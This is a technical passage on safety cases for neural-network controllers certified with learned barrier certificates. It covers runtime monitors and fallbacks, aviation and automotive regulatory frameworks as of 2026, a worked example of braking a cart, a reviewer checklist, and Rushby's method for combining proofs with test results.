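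This limitation is more serious when the system fails quickly. In the earlier example, with λ fixed at 5 and B rising by 0.02 per step, the score reached the alarm threshold of 20 after 32 steps. If B starts at 0.1, it has reached 0.74 by then, which leaves 13 steps before it reaches the unsafe level of 1. If B rises by 0.3 per step instead, the system is unsafe after three steps, when the score is only 15.6. B rises by 0.9 in both cases before the system is unsafe, but the faster rise produces less evidence and leaves less time to respond. Monitors of this kind are therefore much better suited to gradual changes, such as wear, drifting calibration and shifting loads, than to sudden failures such as a burst tyre.

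Even a timely alarm is useful only if the system can still do something safe. At 20 steps per second, those 32 steps take 1.6 seconds. A car at 10 m/s covers 16 metres before the alarm and another 6 while braking at 8 m/s², so the alarm can prevent a collision only if the obstacle was more than 22 metres away when B began to rise. The robot arm had an unusually convenient fallback because it can lock its joints and stay put at any moment. Stopping is riskier for a drone, which falls if it cuts its motors, and for a car on a motorway, where it creates a new danger.

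A fallback therefore needs its own safety argument, including the set of states from which it works, and the monitor must hand over control before the system leaves that set. This argument can be easier to make than one about the main controller, because a braking routine is simple enough to test thousands of times. But the fault that triggers the alarm may also weaken the fallback. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the same car needs 12.5 metres to stop instead of 6. Engineers therefore have to test the fallback under the conditions in which they expect the main certificate to fail.

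## What would make a certificate acceptable evidence

Denney and Pai's *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification* raises two questions about formal verification tools in general, and engineers who cite a verified certificate in a safety case have to answer both. The first is why anyone should trust the tool's output. The second is whether the output, if trustworthy, supports the claim for which the engineers cite it. The earlier proof about braking on a dry road, for example, is trustworthy but does not support a claim about driving in the rain.

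### Opening up the tool's result

According to Denney and Pai, safety cases have largely treated such tools as black boxes and usually cite only the result, in a line such as "barrier certificate: verified". Denney and Pai replace such a line with an evidence argument, which sets out the steps the tool took to reach its result.

Their example is the autopilot of an unmanned aircraft. The safety case claims that the autopilot's code correctly computes the setting of the ailerons, the control surfaces that roll the aircraft, during descent. An engineer first restates this claim in the formal language of AutoCert, a code analysis tool. AutoCert splits the claim into smaller claims about particular places in the code, then splits those until each is a formula that an automatic theorem prover can prove. A person has to inspect any claim that AutoCert can't split. Software then arranges the claims,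 assumptions and proofs as a tree and attaches it to the safety case. A reviewer can follow any branch from the sentence about ailerons down to the proofs that support it.

A similar tree for a barrier certificate could start with "the cart never hits the wall". The next level would state the barrier inequalities for a particular file of network weights, set of equations and domain. Below that, each inequality would split into the regions the verifier checked. People need to read only the top two levels, and Denney and Pai's method can hide the rest, which is essential when a verifier has checked billions of regions. Tolerances, excluded balls and Taylor polynomials would appear at the second level.

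The tree also shows the proof's assumptions. Denney and Pai describe increasing levels of scrutiny for an axiom, from assuming it, to inspecting it, to testing it against an executable model. In a proof about a certificate, the equations of motion are the axioms that most need testing.

An evidence argument makes it much easier to judge whether a result supports a claim. It does less to show that the tool is correct, because a faulty tool can also produce a well-organized argument tree. Denney and Pai leave the argument about the tool to future work.

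### A barrier filter under military airworthiness rules

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) applies assurance arguments to a neural network that controls a vehicle such as an aircraft. It uses MIL-HDBK-516C, the handbook of airworthiness criteria for US military aircraft. These criteria implicitly depend on the controller being simple enough for engineers to verify directly against the vehicle, but direct verification is impractical for a complex neural network.

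One design puts a filter between the network and the vehicle. The filter uses control barrier functions to tell safe commands from unsafe ones, passes on the safe ones, and changes the unsafe ones as little as possible. Engineers then verify the filter and simpler sets of properties of the network and the vehicle, instead of having to verify everything the network might do.

Rowanhill and colleagues went through the control-related criteria in sections 14 and 15 of the handbook and found two that a complex network could not easily meet by the listed methods. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards. The filter only partly meets this criterion, because it prevents only the hazards that its barriers describe. For example, a barrier that keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area does not prevent a collision with another aircraft inside that area.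 Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying every function of the processing system, and they list no limitation on their argument for this criterion.

The argument requires 51 pieces of evidence. Eleven are proofs, equations or other mathematical analyses, eight are analyses of requirements, eight are analyses of simulation inputs, and six are reviews by peers and experts. The published categories add up to 55, perhaps because some items belong to more than one. Mathematical analysis therefore makes up only about a fifth of the evidence, even though the design is built on barrier theory.

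The paper describes an abstract design and the evidence a project would have to collect, but it presents no evidence for a particular aircraft. Rowanhill and colleagues say that they had no time to analyse sections 4 and 6 of the handbook, which deal with systems and control behaviour, and that domain and regulatory experts must always vet arguments like theirs. Their safety claim assumes that the vehicle carries out the filter's commands correctly and that nothing interrupts the filter's control.

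### What changes if the barrier is learned

Rowanhill and colleagues derive their barriers mathematically from the safety constraints and a model of the vehicle. If a project trained a neural barrier instead, some of the evidence would have to change.

| Claim | Evidence for a derived barrier | Change for a learned barrier |
|---|---|---|
| The safety constraint is correct | specification, peer review, sign-off by the authority | none |
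| The vehicle model is good enough | review, more detailed simulation | also show that the verifier analysed this model, with a bound on any approximation |
| The limits on disturbances are right | table of limits, literature and expert review | also show that the verified inequality includes these limits |
| The barrier follows from the constraint and the model | derivation, peer and expert review | replace with a verifier's result for the exact weights and an independent check of it |
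| Control works in corner cases | analysis, expert review, plots of the vehicle's response | add the states where the verifier found the smallest margins |
| Control works in abnormal conditions | analysis, expert review, plots of the vehicle's response | add states outside the verified domain |

The largest change is to the derivation. Experts can't review thousands of weights as they would a formula, so they have to review the inequalities that the verifier checks instead of the barrier itself. Vaisi and colleagues consider learned barriers good candidates for formal certification because they work well in practice, even though the methods that train them generally provide no formal assurance.

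Corner cases also need more attention in a trained barrier than in a formula someone designed, because the designer usually knows where the formula is weakest. A trained barrier can be weak in unexpected places. The quadrotor barrier's condition, for example, often failed during hovering.

If the filter uses several barriers, Rowanhill and colleagues require an analysis showing that it can satisfy all of them at once. Suppose one barrier requires a cart to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more to avoid a wall, while another limits braking to 0.3 m/s² so that the cart behind doesn't hit it. The filter can satisfy either barrier alone but not both together. With learned barriers, a verifier has to rule out such conflicts at every state in the domain, and verifying each barrier separately does not do that.

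The evidence about delays and tracking errors stays much the same, because it mainly concerns the vehicle.

### What existing standards require

DO-178C, the main guidance document for conventional software in civil aviation, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, by Rushby's count. People independent of the developers must do the assurance work for 33 of them. All 71 concern whether the design meets the requirements and whether the code implements the design. None establishes that the assumptions about the world are true, so a project could meet them all with a model that has the wrong braking rate.

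Two supplementary documents cover the questions Denney and Pai raise. DO-330 deals with tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool does its job adequately. How much a project has to show depends on whether it uses the tool for development or verification, and on how the tool could affect safety. DO-333 adds objectives for formal methods. Some require the formal analysis to cover all the requirements, and another requires links between the source code and the requirements. Denney and Pai show that the branches of their tree can supply these links.

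In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. By this reasoning, a learner that proposes certificates needs no qualification, but the verifier does. If a separate program checks every proof, that program needs qualification instead of the verifier. EASA presents this as a principle for discussion, so a project could not yet cite it as a rule.

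*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains why the conventional objectives suit neural networks badly. Engineers normally measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, but a single test can give 100% coverage of a neural network because it exercises every unit to some degree. Engineers also can't trace an individual weight to a requirement. A certificate helps with both problems, since the proof covers every state in the domain and engineers can trace the network as a whole to an inequality.

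AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components, is closer to what a learned certificate needs. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. A formal proof counts as evidence only if developers also justify the claims that the formal property captures the intent of the safety requirement and that the formal model adequately represents both the network and its operating environment.

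Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for networks trained on labelled examples, so parts of it don't fit certificates. For example, developers have to show that their data are balanced between classes. But developers usually train a certificate on sampled states without labels, and an unbalanced sample doesn't weaken the certificate once a verifier has checked the whole domain. If engineers fitted the model of the plant to data, the requirements for relevant, complete and accurate data still apply to the data they used.

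AMLAS also requires verification to be independent of development. The learner–verifier loop breaks this rule, because the learner trains on every counterexample the verifier finds. The same practice would ruin a test set, but it doesn't weaken a proof from a sound verifier. Developers could still meet the purpose of the rule by having a separate team run the final check on the frozen network.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

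EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the comment period had closed in March 2026 and that the agency's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA also took comments until August on a new issue of its technical guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present (EASA, 2026).

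The restrictions have been tightest where certificates would be most useful. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would initially accept no machine learning in components at the two highest assurance levels, and only offline supervised learning at the others. This excluded any neural flight controller whose failure could cause a crash, even with a certificate, and any controller trained by reinforcement learning. EASA was exploring formal analysis of neural networks as a way to meet its objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for developers, but that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods to use to meet them.

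The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network by Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the FAA chose this network because a bad recommendation poses little danger, and they agreed on the evidence needed to show compliance. The FAA's initial approvals are for networks that stop learning before deployment, which suits certificates.

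The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has taken longer than planned. In August 2025, its developers, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026, and the working group's EUROCAE web page lists a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group wants regulators to recognise the standard as a way of showing compliance. A revision of the European guidance on tool qualification is not due until 2029.

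For road vehicles, SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes methods but sets no mandatory requirements. It refers readers to ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on safety throughout the life of an AI system. Rowanhill and colleagues mention that developers also use assurance arguments to show conformance with UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles. Developers who want to cite a learned certificate can therefore draw on several frameworks, but they still have to justify most of the details themselves.

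### A worked safety case

Such a justification might look as follows for a cart with momentum on an indoor track. Let d be its distance from the end wall in metres and v its speed towards the wall in metres per second. A small neural network commands the braking a, up to 1.5 m/s², and the model is

dd/dt = −v, dv/dt = −a.

Suppose training has produced the barrier

B = d − v − 0.1,

a network without a nonlinear layer, which keeps the arithmetic short. B ≥ 0 means that the cart is at least 10 cm farther from the wall than it would travel in one second at its current speed. The cart starts at rest at least 2 metres away, where B is at least 1.9. It can hit the wall only at d = 0 with v ≥ 0, where B is at most −0.1. The remaining condition concerns the line B = 0, where

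dB/dt = a − v.

A verifier proves that a − v is at least 0.3 at every state on this line where the speed is at most 1 m/s. It also proves that the controller slows the cart by at least 0.3 m/s² whenever the speed reaches 1 m/s in either direction, so the speed can't exceed that limit. The domain extends 10 metres from the wall. If the cart backs out of the domain, B is at least 8.9 when it returns, so the proof applies again.

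The controller's sensors may be wrong by up to 1 cm in position and 0.01 m/s in speed, and their readings may be up to 0.05 seconds old. In that time the cart moves at most 5 cm and its speed changes by less than 0.09 m/s. The verifier therefore proves the inequalities for every reading within 6 cm and 0.1 m/s of the true state.

What is left of the margin has to cover errors in braking and rounding. If the real braking differs from the command by at most 0.2 m/s² and rounding adds at most 0.001, then on the real cart

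dB/dt ≥ 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.001 = 0.099

wherever B = 0. The cart can't cross the line, provided that all these limits hold.

The top claim of the safety case is that, on a dry track and with loads up to 20 kg, the cart does not hit the end wall. It rests on six sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The inequalities imply that the modelled cart never hits the wall | the argument above, reviewed by someone who did not train the network | a mistake that both the author and the reviewer missed |
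| The inequalities hold for these weights throughout the domain | verifier's result, with a proof checked by a separate program | wrong input file, bug in the checker |
| The onboard program computes the same braking to within 0.001 m/s² | rounding bound, matching checksum, comparison on test inputs | compiler or processor fault |
| Real braking is within 0.2 m/s² of the command | 300 stops with different loads, none outside the limit | rare larger errors, worn brakes |
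| Readings are within 6 cm and 0.1 m/s | calibration records, measured delays | sensor failure between calibrations |
| A separate brake stops the cart if a limit no longer holds | tests from the fastest and closest permitted states | a cause that weakens both brakes |

The verified certificate is the evidence for only one of the six claims, but it also makes the braking tests more useful. On their own, 300 successful stops would be evidence only about similar stops. Given the proof, the engineers need the tests to establish only the braking error, and the proof then covers every combination of distance and speed.

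That number is also the weakest part of the case. If 300 stops are all within the limit, the usual calculation gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of stops exceed it. If the cart stops 200 times a day, two stops a day could still exceed the limit.

Exceeding the limit doesn't necessarily cause a collision. Suppose a wet floor halves the braking. At 1 m/s and 1.1 metres from the wall, where B = 0, the controller commands at least 1.3 m/s² of braking but the cart may get only 0.65. At that rate dB/dt is −0.35, so the certificate fails. If the controller kept braking at the same rate, the cart would still stop after about 0.77 metres, 33 cm short of the wall. But nobody has verified that the controller keeps braking this way beyond the line B = 0. The separate brake provides some protection here, though the engineers have to test it on a wet floor too.

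The full safety case for the cart also needs a branch about people on the track, to which this certificate contributes nothing.

### A checklist for reviewers

The same questions arise for other controllers. Before accepting a certificate as evidence, a reviewer should be able to confirm that:

1. The case states the exact inequalities that the verifier checked, with every tolerance, excluded region and approximation, and claims no more than they prove.
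2. It gives the domain and the set of starting states that the theorem covers, and explains why the system stays in the domain.
3. It gives the margin in physical units and subtracts all known errors from it.
4. A separate program has checked the proof. Where no such program exists, a second verifier with different code has repeated the check.
5. The weights and code on the machine match the ones in the proof, and a bound on rounding errors applies to its processor.
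6. Tests on the real system, under the conditions of use, support every limit on model error.
7. A monitor watches for conditions outside those limits, and the fallback works from the states where the monitor may trigger it.
8. The case lists the changes that invalidate the certificate and the evidence that has to be renewed after each.

Some of these items matter more than others. A reviewer should reject the certificate if the exact statement is missing, because nobody knows what the verifier proved, or if the weights don't match, because the proof is about a different controller. A missing proof checker leaves more room for doubt, but may be acceptable for a slow cart in an empty warehouse. A monitor may add little if the physics is simple and the operator inspects the brakes every morning. EASA likewise wants the assurance effort to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI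 system.

Change control is easy to neglect because the old certificate still looks valid after a change. Retraining the cart's weights requires a new proof, a new rounding bound and possibly new braking tests. A new processor requires a new rounding bound and new measurements of the delay. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under EASA's guidance, such a change requires an analysis of which objectives to reassess, and that the earlier approval doesn't carry over automatically. New tyres require new braking tests, but no new proof if the error stays within 0.2 m/s².

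A new obstacle changes the safety constraint itself. If engineers use the local repair method of Lv and colleagues, the safety case also needs evidence for the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, controller and certificate, because the repaired proof depends on them.

### Combining a proof with test results

Rushby describes a simple way to combine confidence from a proof with results from testing. Let p be the probability that the system has no faults, and q the probability that a faulty system fails on a given run. A system without faults never fails, so the probability of a failure on the next run is

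(1 − p) · q.

Early regulation of nuclear protection systems seems to have assumed that the system was faulty (p = 0), and typically required enough testing to show that q was below 1 in 1,000. If other evidence had supported p = 0.9, showing that q was below 1 in 100 would have been enough. At 95% confidence, that takes about 300 runs without a failure instead of 3,000.

The value of p has to account for everything that could be wrong, including the model and the requirements. For the cart, even a perfect proof can't raise p above the engineers' confidence that the braking error stays below 0.2 m/s².

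Over many runs, a proof contributes something that testing can't. The probability of completing n runs without a failure is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same. If p is 0.9, the system has at least a 90% chance of never failing.

Clean test runs raise this figure, but by how much depends on q, which nobody knows. Rushby cites a result by Strigini and Povyakalo that gives the most pessimistic answer. Suppose the system has completed 1,000 runs without a failure, and let y be the probability that a faulty system would also have done so. The probability that the next 1,000 runs are clean too is

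(p + (1 − p)y²) / (p + (1 − p)y).

If y is close to 0, the tests would have revealed a fault. If it is close to 1, a fault hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case lies in between, where a fault is rare enough to escape the tests about half the time but common enough to show up later. Choosing the worst y for each p gives:

| Confidence before testing that the system has no faults | Chance that the next 1,000 runs are clean, at worst |
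|---|---|
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 97.4% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

For comparison, someone who gives the proof no credit and considers every failure rate equally likely before testing would put the chance at about 50% after the same tests. Even moderate confidence in a proof therefore makes the test results much more informative. The calculation assumes that future runs happen under the same conditions as the tests and that nobody retrains the controller in between.

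Rushby uses this model to explain how aircraft certification can work. One type of airliner may make 100 million flights or more, while test pilots make perhaps 1,000 before certification. That many test flights cannot support a prediction for the whole life of the type. But regulators initially need confidence only in the first months of service with a small fleet. If those flights are free of failures, they support a prediction for a longer period and a larger fleet. Operators could introduce a certified neural controller in the same way, starting with a few machines, but each retraining would reset the count of failure-free runs to zero.

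### How likely a proof is to be wrong

The table requires a number for confidence in the proof, but a theorem is either true or false. Rushby interprets p, the probability that a system has no faults, as the share of faultless systems among all those that similar teams and methods might produce for the same requirements. Likewise, the probability that a proof is wrong describes the process that produced the proof.

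In principle, a track record could supply the probability that a certificate is correct. To show with 95% confidence that a verification pipeline produces faulty certificates less than once in 1,000 times, engineers would have to examine about 3,000 of its certificates thoroughly enough to reveal any fault, and find none. The strict recheck of existing pipelines covered 19 certificates from several tools, so for now any figure for that probability, such as 99%, is a judgement.

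Some probabilities are too high to be credible on any evidence. Aviation guidance associates catastrophic failures with a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. If every fault is assumed to cause a failure eventually, p, the probability that the system has no faults, would have to be at least 0.999999999, which Rushby calls "completely implausible". A proof does not make it plausible, because people can still choose the wrong model, write the wrong specification or install the wrong file.

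A strict reading of "no faults" can also be too demanding. A rounding error may cause a barrier condition to fail in a region a billionth of a metre wide. The theorem is then false for the deployed code, but the violation will probably never matter. Rushby mentions a variant of the model in which a system is "quasi fault-free" if it has either no faults or only a minuscule probability of failure. This variant suits certificates better, but engineers then have to show that the remaining violations are that rare in use.

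Rough numbers can still help a team decide where to focus its effort. If there is a 1% chance that a verifier wrongly accepts a certificate and a 0.5% chance that the specification is wrong, the total chance of an invalid result is about 1.5%. Adding a second verifier with the same error rate, which fails independently of the first, reduces the total to about 0.51%. A third would reduce it by only 0.01 percentage points, because all three verifiers would check against the same wrong specification. A review that halved the chance of a specification error would reduce the total by 0.25 points.
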